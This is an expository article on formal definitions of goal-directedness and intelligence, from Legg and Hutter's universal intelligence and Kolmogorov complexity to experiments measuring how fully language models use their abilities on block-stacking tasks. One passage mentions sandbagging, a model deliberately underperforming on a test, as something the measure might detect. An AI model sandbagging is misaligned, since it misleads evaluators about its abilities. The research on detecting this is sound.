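# Formal definitions of goal-directed behaviour and intelligence in agents

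## Agents, environments and goals in mathematical form

Formal work on agency tries to define mathematically what it means to pursue a goal and to be intelligent. An agent may be a person, an animal, a thermostat or a computer program, so theorists leave out brains and feelings and describe it only by what it takes in and what it does. They borrow most of their tools from reinforcement learning (the study of how a machine can learn from reward), the theory of computation and the philosophy of mind.

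Definitions in this area address two questions: how well an agent achieves a known goal, and whether a goal explains the agent's behaviour. An engineer building a chess program faces the first, because she knows what counts as winning and needs to score the program's play. A biologist watching an unfamiliar animal circle a pond faces the second, with only the behaviour to go on. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, since a bad chess player is still trying to win, while a boulder rolling into a valley does very well by the goal of getting downhill, though nobody needs that goal to explain its motion. Definitions of goal-directedness mostly address the second question, and definitions of intelligence mostly address the first. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy informal definitions of intelligence and settled on "an agent's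 ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

### The loop of observations and actions

The following example is adapted from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). A mouse stands between two squares, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right one. The mouse sees where the cheese is and takes one step. It steps towards the cheese and gets it with probability 0.8, and steps the other way and misses it with probability 0.2. Getting the cheese counts +1 and missing it counts −1.

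The general scheme extends this example to more steps. At each time step, the environment produces an observation and the agent produces an action. The sequence so far, o₁a₁o₂a₂…, is the *history*. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines the agent by a *policy*, π, which gives the probability of each action after each history, and the *environment* by μ, which gives the probability of each observation after each history. For the mouse, μ assigns probability 0.5 to "cheese on the left" as the first observation, π assigns 0.8 to a left step after that observation, and μ then assigns probability 1 to "cheese obtained".

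Multiplying these numbers along a history gives the probability of the whole course of events. The mouse has four possible histories:

| Cheese | Step | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 | +1 |
| left | right | ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 | −1 |
| right | right | ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 | +1 |
| right | left | ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 | −1 |

A policy may use the entire past or ignore it, and it may be random or deterministic. The definition does not restrict how the agent arrives at its probabilities. Legg and Hutter allow an uncomputable function, or a human pressing buttons on a keyboard. Two systems that would act alike after every possible history therefore count as the same agent, even if they work differently inside. Whoever applies the definition also has to decide where the agent stops and the environment begins. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) assumes a clearly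 identified system with inputs and outputs, as does most of the literature.

### Utility, time and the best policy

A *utility function*, written U, turns a goal into numbers. It assigns a number to each history, higher meaning better by the goal in question. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its history:

V(π, μ) = Σ P(h) · U(h), summed over all histories h.

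For the mouse this comes to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

The figure of 0.6 depends on the scale, which is a convention. If cheese counted 10 and no cheese counted 0, the same mouse would score 8, and policies would rank in the same order. In general, adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change how it ranks policies. Anyone who wants to compare scores across goals must therefore also choose a zero and a unit.

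Authors differ over where to put the goal. Legg and Hutter make it part of the environment. Each observation arrives with a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible. They use rewards because a tester cannot assume that a machine understands instructions, just as experimenters guide a rat with food because they cannot explain the task to it. In this set-up, changing the goal means changing the environment. Orseau and colleagues instead write the utility function separately, as a rule that scores histories. To explain the mouse's behaviour, an observer can then hold the mouse and its surroundings fixed and ask which of several goals best accounts for its steps.

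Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2 per step, and then earns 1.0 per step for ever. After 100 steps their totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at step 640 and leads after that. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards get. The usual way to set this is *discounting*, which multiplies the reward at step i by γⁱ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 now if it is ten steps ahead, and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead. On a scale where constant full reward scores 1, the quick agent scores 0.90 at this discount rate and the explorer about 0.21. With γ = 0.999, the explorer scores 0.94 and the quick agent still scores 0.90.

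The choice of discount factor γ is a judgement about patience, separate from the agent's skill. An agent with γ = 0.95 looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 20 steps ahead, and Legg and Hutter object that for any such horizon some task needs a longer one. Orseau and colleagues keep γ, but Legg and Hutter's measure drops it and admits only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how its reward is spread over time, so the judgement about patience becomes part of the environment's definition instead of the agent's.

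A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected utility. In principle, one can find an optimal policy by working backwards. After any history, the value of an action is the average, over the environment's possible responses, of the immediate utility plus the discounted value of acting optimally from then on. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest value. The mouse's optimal policy is to step towards the cheese every time, which gives an expected utility of 1. A blindfolded mouse could do no better than 0, since any step it chose would be towards the cheese only half the time. The optimal policy therefore depends on what the agent can observe as well as on what it can do.

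Working backwards over whole histories soon becomes unmanageable, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. A *Markov decision process* is an environment in which a compact summary, the *state*, makes the rest of the history unnecessary. The current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and of the reward, and the agent sees the state. In the grid world that Orseau and colleagues use for their experiments, the state is a row and a column, and at least one optimal policy depends only on these. If the agent gets only a partial or noisy signal of the state, the environment is a *partially observable* Markov decision process. MacDermott and colleagues give a second mouse as their example. The cheese is at the far left or far right of a row of squares. The mouse knows neither its own position nor that of the cheese, but at each of two steps it smells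 which way the cheese lies. This mouse can simply move towards the current smell, but in harder cases a good policy also has to use earlier signals.

### Accomplishment, competence and ideal performance

It is easy to confuse three quantities when describing an agent as "doing well". The names used for them here are working labels, not standard terms.

*Accomplishment* is the utility actually obtained in a given run, including the effects of luck. *Competence* is a policy's expected utility over a stated range of circumstances, which averages out luck. *Ideal performance* is the highest expected utility that any policy in a stated class can reach. On a given morning, the mouse's accomplishment is either +1 or −1. Its competence is 0.6 when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Ideal performance is 1 if the class contains every policy. If a bad leg sends one in five of the mouse's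 steps the wrong way regardless of its intention, and the class contains only policies the mouse can carry out with that leg, ideal performance is 0.6, which the mouse has already reached.

Legg and Hutter use a story to separate accomplishment from competence. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying yes, and the questioner keeps it otherwise. By the thirteenth round any sensible player has noticed the pattern and answers yes, but this time the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player who hadn't seen the pattern might have said no and lived, and so accomplished more. Legg and Hutter still hold that yes was the more intelligent answer given what the player knew, because in most games that begin this way, yes wins the note.

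The argument depends heavily on the phrase "most games that begin this way". If questioners usually shot anyone who said yes in round thirteen, no would be the competent answer, and the player who had seemed sensible would be the foolish one. Competence can't be assigned a value until someone specifies the range of circumstances and how much each counts.

### Weighing environments by their simplicity

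The range for the mouse was easy to state because there were only two possibilities, left and right, with even odds. For an agent that might face anything at all, theorists need a principled way to spread probability over every possible environment. The usual one starts from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with an intelligence-test question that asks what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k gives 10. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well but gives 58. Test-setters mark 10, the answer from the simpler rule, as correct.

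*Kolmogorov complexity* turns "simplest" into a number. The complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = the smallest length of p such that M(p) = x,

where M is the *reference machine*, a universal computer on which the program p runs. One may think of M as a choice of programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no such shortcut, and counting shows why. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short programs, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

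An environment is a rule that a program can specify, so its complexity is the length of the shortest such program. Random outcomes do not make the rule complex. For example, a short program can specify that a coin lands heads or tails with probability one half each, even though a long record of the tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

The choice of machine changes K by at most a constant. Given two machines M and N, some program of length c lets N imitate M. Any program for M runs on N when this program is placed in front of it, so a string's complexity on N exceeds its complexity on M by at most c bits. The same argument with M and N swapped gives another constant. Neither constant depends on the string, so for very long strings the difference is negligible relative to their length. Legg and Hutter add that the constant will be small for reasonable machines, but the proof doesn't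 guarantee this, since for any chosen string there is a machine on which it has a one-bit program.

A *universal prior* converts these lengths into probabilities. Each computable hypothesis gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. If the rule 2k took 10 bits and the long polynomial took 50, the short rule would start about a trillion times as probable. When observations come in, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened, and hypotheses that ruled it out drop to zero. The two number rules keep this ratio until the fifth number appears. The halving also makes the additive constant matter more than it seemed to. A shift of 20 bits between two machines is trivial compared with the length of a million-bit program, but it changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

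Theorists score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what occurred, and the loss is the negative of this score. Someone who gives each side of a fair coin a probability of one half scores log ½ = −0.69 in natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 (one bit in base 2), whichever side comes up. *Entropy* is the average loss of a predictor who knows the true probabilities, and it measures how random a source is. It is 0.69 for a fair coin, 0.50 for a coin that lands heads four times in five, and 0 for a coin with two heads.

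Orseau and colleagues rely on a guarantee that the universal prior has by this measure. If the true rule has a program of 100 bits, a predictor who starts from the universal prior loses at most 100 bits more in total than someone who knew the rule from the outset, however long the sequence runs. This is because the prior's forecast is a weighted sum that includes the true rule with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the probability it gives to the data is always at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability the true rule gives. No program can compute K, so researchers can only approximate it, and in practice they replace the universal prior with something cruder.

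### Explaining behaviour by a goal

Everything so far starts from a utility function and derives behaviour from it. Explanation goes in the opposite direction, from behaviour to goals, and most formal treatments of it go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. The player could take the *physical stance* and trace currents through the circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The player could also take the *design stance* and follow the program step by step, but the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict that way. The remaining option is the *intentional stance*, in which the player works out the best move, given the rules and the goal of checkmate, and expects the computer to make it.

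Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described how to predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the thing ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. Ten years earlier, Dennett had used the example of a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way it will go without studying maze experiments. In his view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. A formal theory of goal-directedness can use the predictive test without accepting that claim about minds.

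Orseau and colleagues take three cases from Dennett to show where the stance pays:

- **A falling stone.** "It wants to reach the ground" leaves open why the path is a parabola and not some other curve. Newton's laws give the path directly, so the goal adds nothing.
- **A thermostat.** "If the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally short and predict about equally well. The thermostat sits on the border.
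- **A game-playing computer.** Their instance is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

The Go network plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. It then only reacts to the current board position, but a description of its goal is still far shorter than a description of its weights. Taking the intentional stance toward a machine therefore does not require finding deliberation inside it.

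Any behaviour can be explained by some goal, so a formal version of the intentional stance needs a way to penalise goals invented after the fact. Dennett raised this problem himself, using a lectern as his example. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and it would behave as predicted. Dennett replied that this gives the audience no new prediction, since they already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to fit. Orseau and colleagues propose weighting each candidate goal by the length of its description, as the universal prior does for mechanical rules.

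## Accomplishment, competence and ideal performance

When the goal and the environment are both known, nobody has to guess what an agent is after, and the remaining task is to turn its results into a score. The mouse's expected utility of 0.6 depends on the scale of +1 and −1, so it doesn't yet show whether the mouse is doing well. Theorists usually take a zero and a unit from two other policies. A *baseline policy*, most often random action, marks 0, and the ideal policy marks 1:

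normalised performance = (policy − baseline) / (ideal − baseline),

where each term is an expected utility.

Random stepping yields 0 and the ideal for a mouse that can see the cheese is 1, so the score is (0.6 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.6. The score equals the expected utility here only because the baseline is 0 and the ideal is 1. On the scale of 10 and 0, the mouse gets 8, random stepping gets 5 and the ideal is 10, so the score is (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. The score stays the same because a constant added to the utilities cancels in the subtractions and a multiplier cancels in the division.

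*Regret* is the ideal minus what the policy achieves, in the original unit. The mouse's regret is 0.4 on the first scale and 2 on the second. This makes regret awkward for comparing tasks but useful when the unit is meaningful, as with money or centimetres. A limit on regret can also define when an agent is good enough without requiring it to be optimal.

Both numbers describe competence, which nobody observes directly. Over 30 runs the average has a standard error of about 0.15, so an observer could easily see an average of 0.4 or 0.8 and misjudge the mouse. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

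Random action isn't always the natural baseline. Goodwin (1993), in *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, a Carnegie Mellon technical report, considers the task of watering a lawn while it is raining. An agent achieves this by doing nothing, and can fail only by interfering, for example by holding an umbrella over the grass. If the baseline is idleness, it already equals the ideal, and the formula divides by zero. If the baseline is random action, and random action sometimes opens the umbrella, an idle agent gets the maximum score. Goodwin also mentions the task of getting the sun to rise tomorrow. Every agent succeeds, so the policy, the baseline and the ideal perform equally whatever baseline is chosen, and the score is undefined.

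### What the agent could have done

The ideal is harder to define than the baseline because it depends on which policies count as possible. Suppose a mouse can't see the cheese but can smell it, and the smell points the right way 80% of the time. If the mouse always follows the smell, its expected utility is again 0.6. Ignoring the smell would yield 0 and going against it −0.6, so following it is the best this mouse can do. Its regret is 0.4 compared with a mouse that can see the cheese, but 0 compared with the best a mouse can do by smell alone.

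Goodwin's report divides an agent into effectors (the parts that act on the world), sensors, and a controller that receives signals from the sensors and sends commands to the effectors. An agent is *successful* if it accomplishes its task from every permitted starting condition. It is *capable* if some agent with the same effectors would be successful, even if that agent needed better sensors and a better controller. It is *perceptive* if some agent with the same effectors and sensors would be successful, even if that agent needed a better controller. Goodwin judges success by outward behaviour alone, so "open your umbrella if it is raining" qualifies as a task, but "find out whether it is raining" doesn't, because nobody can observe what the agent has concluded.

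These definitions are all-or-nothing, and a mouse that sometimes misses the cheese is not successful. Goodwin therefore adds graded versions. Expected success is the agent's expected utility. Expected perceptiveness is the highest expected success of any agent with the same sensors and effectors, and expected capability is the highest for any agent with the same effectors. They come apart for three mice that get the cheese equally often:

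| Mouse | Expected success | Expected perceptiveness | Expected capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the cheese, chooses wrongly one time in five | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Smells the cheese, always follows the smell | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sees the cheese, has a leg that slips one time in five | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Improving these mice would mean working on the brain of the seeing mouse, the nose of the smelling mouse and the leg of the lame one. The part that needs work in each mouse cannot be inferred from the expected utility of 0.6.

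Goodwin holds the body fixed and lets the controller vary freely, but controllers have limits too. The seeing mouse may err because it is careless or because its brain can do no better. Holding the brain completely fixed leaves only one policy in the class, the one the mouse actually follows. The ideal is then 0.6, the score is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and every agent that beats the baseline gets a perfect score. If nothing about the brain is fixed, the score measures success at the task and doesn't distinguish carelessness from inability. A measure of how hard an agent tries needs a class between these two, which fixes the agent's abilities but not how it uses them.

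### Testing language models against their own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a measure on such an intermediate class. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and write it as

GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀]).

Here R is the *return*, the sum of rewards over a run, and E[…] is its expected value. π₀ is the policy of acting at random, and the maximum is taken over all policies π′ at the agent's own capability level c. A mouse that always follows its nose, which is right 80% of the time, scores 0.6/0.6 = 1 even though it misses the cheese in 20% of runs, so an agent can score 1 on a task it often fails. A mouse that follows its nose only 90% of the time gets the cheese 74% of the time, for an expected utility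 of 0.48, and scores 0.48/0.6 = 0.8.

It is difficult to find out what an agent could have done when the only direct evidence is what it did. Everitt and colleagues deal with this by choosing tasks that split into parts and testing each part separately. They tested large language models on a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model typed commands to measure, lift or stack a block and received a written reply. Each height measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the true height, and the researchers told the models that they could measure as often as they liked.

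| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, heights unknown | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible, and state the answer | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, selecting the best |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same puzzle and build the towers | The same three, and building a prescribed arrangement |
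| Combined | Solve the puzzle and build the towers, heights unknown | All five |

Plan and Execute added obstacles. Each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each reply had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

Information Gathering shows how the calculation works. In one trial of the separate height test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block three times, got 8.90, 10.47 and 8.41 cm, and submitted the average, 9.26 cm. The true height was 9.46 cm, so the error was −0.20 cm. Everitt and colleagues collected many such errors for each model. They then took the blocks from the tower task, added randomly drawn errors to the true heights and recorded which two blocks would have looked tallest. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate the average height of the tower the model would have built if it had measured as carefully as in the separate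 test.

In a made-up example, suppose the blocks are 9, 8.5 and 8 cm high. The best tower is 17.5 cm, and a tower of two random blocks averages 17 cm. If the simulation averages 17.45 cm and the model's real towers average 17.3 cm, the model's goal-directedness is 0.3/0.45 = 0.67. Measured against the best possible tower instead, it would score 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Careful measuring matters because, with one reading of each block, the 8 cm block looks taller than the 8.5 cm block about a third of the time. With nine readings of each, this happens about a tenth of the time.

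The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on Information Gathering and the Combined task it was unclear from the data whether they fell short. In a short commentary, *GDM paper*, Kwa (2025) puts these two above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%.

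Much of the shortfall came from taking too few measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when finding the height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers.

Goal-directedness also differed from success. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built about as well within the larger task as in the separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly flawless in the separate test but did no better than the others on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

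A rival explanation is that language models do worse as their context gets longer. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation that was at least as long as the original. The models generally did better than when they were given the whole task at once, so context length can't be the full explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

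The researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The first prompt moderately raised its results on Information Gathering and the second lowered them, most clearly with five blocks. The researchers also report that even the encouraged model performed far below what full use of its abilities would have achieved. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same model was so close to full goal-directedness on this task that they couldn't be sure there was a gap.

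The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a test in which a tower of 15 blocks kept collapsing and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The evidence is suggestive at best, since every test involved stacking or measuring blocks.

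### When the estimate of capability is wrong

Everitt and colleagues note that a score above 1 would mean that the tester had misjudged the agent's capability. If the tester believes that the smelling mouse's nose is right only 70% of the time, the supposed ideal is 0.4 and the mouse scores 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the tester instead believes that the nose is right 90% of the time, the supposed ideal is 0.8 and the mouse scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The mouse then appears not to have done everything it could, although it did, and the tester cannot detect the mistake from the score alone.

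An underestimate can also go unnoticed. For example, a mouse whose nose is right 90% of the time but which follows it only seven times in eight gets the cheese 80% of the time, so its true score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If it is equally careless when the tester checks its nose, the tester will record an accuracy of 80%, compute an ideal of 0.6 and give it a perfect score. The method therefore depends on agents trying harder in the small tests than in the large task. Everitt and colleagues state this assumption and argue that the results support it, because the models made less effort in the larger tasks. That finding shows that the models tried harder in the small tests, but they may still not have tried their hardest.

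Low scores also need careful interpretation. A model may be able to do each part of a task but not work out how the parts fit together, which is a failure of planning rather than effort. The transcripts suggest that this was rare, though some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Developers also train models to answer briefly and finish promptly. A model that stops after one reading may be pursuing that goal, but the measure covers only the goal in the instructions.

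Kwa's main complaint is that the test is close to saturated. The best models score above 95%, so it could hardly detect that a later model is more goal-directed. He adds that it works only for tasks that split cleanly into parts from which the overall result can be calculated. He still thinks it could help spot *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test, because an unexpectedly low score from a normally diligent model would be a warning sign.

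Newer models have since superseded all eight, so the scores describe the technology of early 2025. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) later returned to the all-policies ideal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, move through grids of between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares to a marked goal, and compared each move with the optimal ones. The share of optimal moves fell as the size of the grids and the number of walls increased. This raises the problem of capability again because, as the researchers acknowledge, a consistent failure of this kind may reflect limited ability rather than a lack of direction towards the goal.

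One of their comparisons avoids this problem. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the task easier and the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Inability probably doesn't explain these detours, because the model had mastered the harder version of the task. The detours had little effect on results, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

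Another test had two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model reached the goal less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but a slightly larger share of its moves was optimal (76.0% against 74.3%). Whether the key made the model perform worse depends on whether one measures performance by how often it reaches the goal or by the share of its moves that are optimal, and one has to choose between these measures before normalising.

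An average over runs also hides changes within a run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal and then pressured them towards competing goals. All the models drifted to some degree, though the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

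### Counting possibilities instead of utilities

An ideal is hard to estimate, and a utility scale takes some arbitrary choices. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that needs neither. It requires only a ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent reached, divides by the total number of outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm in base 2:

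optimisation power = −log₂(share of possibilities at least as good as the one reached).

The result is in bits. Reaching the best of eight outcomes takes 3 bits, and reaching the second best takes 2. Each extra bit means the agent hit a target half as large.

The mouse has two possible outcomes, cheese and no cheese. Cheese is the better of the two, so a mouse that always gets it exerts −log₂(½) = 1 bit. Yudkowsky adds that one can also rate a plan against all possible plans, given its likely consequences and a utility function. The mouse has four deterministic policies: always step towards the cheese (expected utility 1), always away from it (−1), always left (0), or always right (0). Stepping towards the cheese is the best of the four, so by this measure the same mouse exerts −log₂(¼) = 2 bits.

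Optimisation power depends even more on the reference set when the set includes random policies. Only one of the four deterministic policies does at least as well as the mouse that errs one time in five, so that mouse exerts 2 bits, the same as the flawless mouse. A random policy can be described by two probabilities, one for stepping towards the cheese when it is on the left and one for when it is on the right. If all pairs of probabilities are equally likely, only 8% do at least as well as the erring mouse, which gives it 3.6 bits. Perfect policies then have probability zero, so the flawless mouse's optimisation power is infinite.

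Yudkowsky defines optimisation power as the improbability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, so it depends on a prior measure of how likely outcomes would be if nothing were optimising. The number of bits has a definite meaning when this measure comes from the physics or the rules of a game. If it comes from someone's list of options, each treated as equally likely, the number changes with how the options are divided. For example, a mouse that gets the cheese scores 1 bit if the options are "cheese" and "no cheese", but about 1.6 bits if "no cheese" is split into "no cheese, on the left" and "no cheese, on the right".

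An agent that acts at random can also average more than zero bits. A mouse that steps at random gets the cheese half the time and scores 1 bit when it does, so it averages half a bit. Because the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, it ignores how much better one is than another. The second-best of three outcomes scores 0.6 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

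One reader of the post compared a landscape with a single hill to one with many hills. If the highest points make up the same share of each landscape, reaching them counts for the same number of bits, although walking uphill is enough in the first and may leave a climber stuck on a minor peak in the second. Yudkowsky replied that this concerned how much effort a search takes, and that he meant to measure only how small a target it hits. Another reader objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky describes intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than equating it with bits in any one domain, so his description also covers the resources an agent uses and the range of its abilities.

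Scoring an optimiser is also different from detecting one. Yudkowsky takes a highly optimised outcome as strong evidence that something optimised it, but one reader pointed out that this doesn't follow from the number of bits alone. Chance produces a 10-bit result only about once in a thousand tries. Yet if any optimiser at work would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there was none.

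### Whether pursuing a goal requires being good at it

All these measures are based on results, but some theorists object to using results to decide whether an agent has a goal at all. *Focus: you are allowed to be bad at accomplishing your goals* (Shimi, 2020) gives the example of AlphaGo playing AlphaZero, a stronger program from the same company. AlphaGo will consistently lose, but it would be odd to conclude that it has stopped trying to win.

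The formulas above work badly in this case. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and that AlphaGo loses every game to AlphaZero, as a random player does. If some possible policy could win, AlphaGo's normalised performance is 0, the same as the random player's. Everitt and colleagues' measure is undefined, because AlphaGo's best possible score equals the random player's score of −1, which makes the denominator zero. One would have to pick opponents that AlphaGo sometimes beats, or count points on the board instead of wins. A capability-relative measure can allow for an agent's limited ability, but only on a task where trying affects the result.

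Shimi's alternative, *focus*, is based on a system's actions instead of its results. A goal is a set of states, with a reward of 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. Reinforcement learning on this reward produces many policies, including mediocre ones from partway through training. A system's focus is high if its own policy is close to any of these. A learner that starts with random steps and gradually turns towards the cheese will at some point step towards it 80% of the time, so the erring mouse would count as fully focused.

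Shimi acknowledges that if training may start from any policy and stop at once, every policy belongs to the collection and has maximal focus for every goal. He suggests requiring a minimum amount of training, perhaps enough to update the estimated value of every state. Readers replied that in Go this would be far too much, since a program that had visited every state would be extremely strong, and the definition would again require competence. Every policy is also optimal for the trivial goal of being in any state at all, so every system has full focus on it. Shimi therefore has to discount goals by how easy they are to satisfy. He later conceded in the comments that reinforcement learning might be the wrong tool.

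Another comment on the post distinguishes competence from effort. An agent that searches for a plan may lack competence, meaning it has a poor sense of which options are promising, or it may have a good sense of this but put in little effort, meaning it spends little time searching. Everitt and colleagues try to draw the same distinction in their experiments, using measurements per block as a rough gauge of effort.

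The case for keeping some competence in the definition assumes that an agent is goal-directed when citing its goal helps to predict its behaviour. A commenter on Shimi's post imagines a player that can't learn the rules of the game. Knowing that it wants to win helps to predict only that it will keep playing. Shimi allows that a minimum of competence may be necessary, since below some level of play it becomes debatable whether anyone is trying to win.

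How much this matters depends on what one thinks a goal is. If goals are facts about an agent's inner workings, competence only helps an observer to find them, and an utterly inept agent could still have one. For Dennett, having a goal consists in being predictable by it, so an agent doesn't have a goal that fails to predict its behaviour. AlphaGo doesn't have to beat AlphaZero to have the goal of winning on either view. Its moves remain easier to predict on the assumption that it wants to win, even in games that it loses.

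There is a similar dispute about intelligence. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a person who loses both legs becomes less intelligent because they can no longer achieve many goals, even though their reasoning hasn't changed. One remedy is to compare controllers while holding the body fixed, as Goodwin's definitions allow. A more drastic one is to call success at goals "competence" and keep "intelligence" for the process by which an agent acquires and repairs its knowledge. An agent whose habits already suit its surroundings can succeed without using that process, so testing for it requires changing something, such as covering one of the agent's eyes, and seeing how well the agent recovers. The "wide range of environments" in Legg and Hutter's definition partly tests for this process too, since no fixed set of habits suits them all.

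## Intelligence as average success across all computable environments

Finding cheese and stacking blocks are single tasks, and a high score on one of them may reflect a narrow skill. Legg and Hutter wanted a score for general ability. They began with ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, including Robert Sternberg and Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905. Practically all of these definitions describe an individual dealing with an outside situation. They link intelligence to success, mostly without specifying the goal. Many also stress learning and adaptation, which matter only if the individual doesn't fully know the situation in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Their definition doesn't mention reasoning, planning or memory because they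 regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and a machine might achieve the same effect by other means.

### From the definition to a formula

Legg and Hutter's formal measure, *universal intelligence*, is an agent's competence across all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. They exclude uncomputable environments because nobody could test an agent in one on a computer and most have no structure to learn. Some critics object that the physical universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that no known law of physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense, and that even if one were found, a computable approximation would still be accurate in a huge range of situations.

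This leaves infinitely many environments, and they can't all count equally. If each had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity. If each had a weight of zero, every agent would score zero. Legg and Hutter therefore take the weights from the universal prior, so that an environment μ counts 2^(−K(μ)). On their reference machine no program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1. The score is

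Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the class,

where Υ is the Greek letter upsilon. It always lies between 0 and 1.

Many other weights would have a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose these because they want agents that follow Occam's razor to do better on average. In the game with the twenty banknotes, "yes always wins" has a shorter program than "yes wins except in round thirteen". If the exception takes ten more bits to specify, the second game has 1/1024 of the weight of the first, so an agent that keeps saying yes gains far more in the first game than it loses in the second.

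The weights also resolve an objection based on the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Those theorems assume that every problem has equal weight, so a world where a pattern breaks off counts as much as one where it continues. Under the universal prior, the world with the break usually gets less weight because the break takes extra bits to describe.

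Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. A specialist excels in the simplest and a generalist does well in the other two:

| Environment | Weight | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.55** | **0.5375** |

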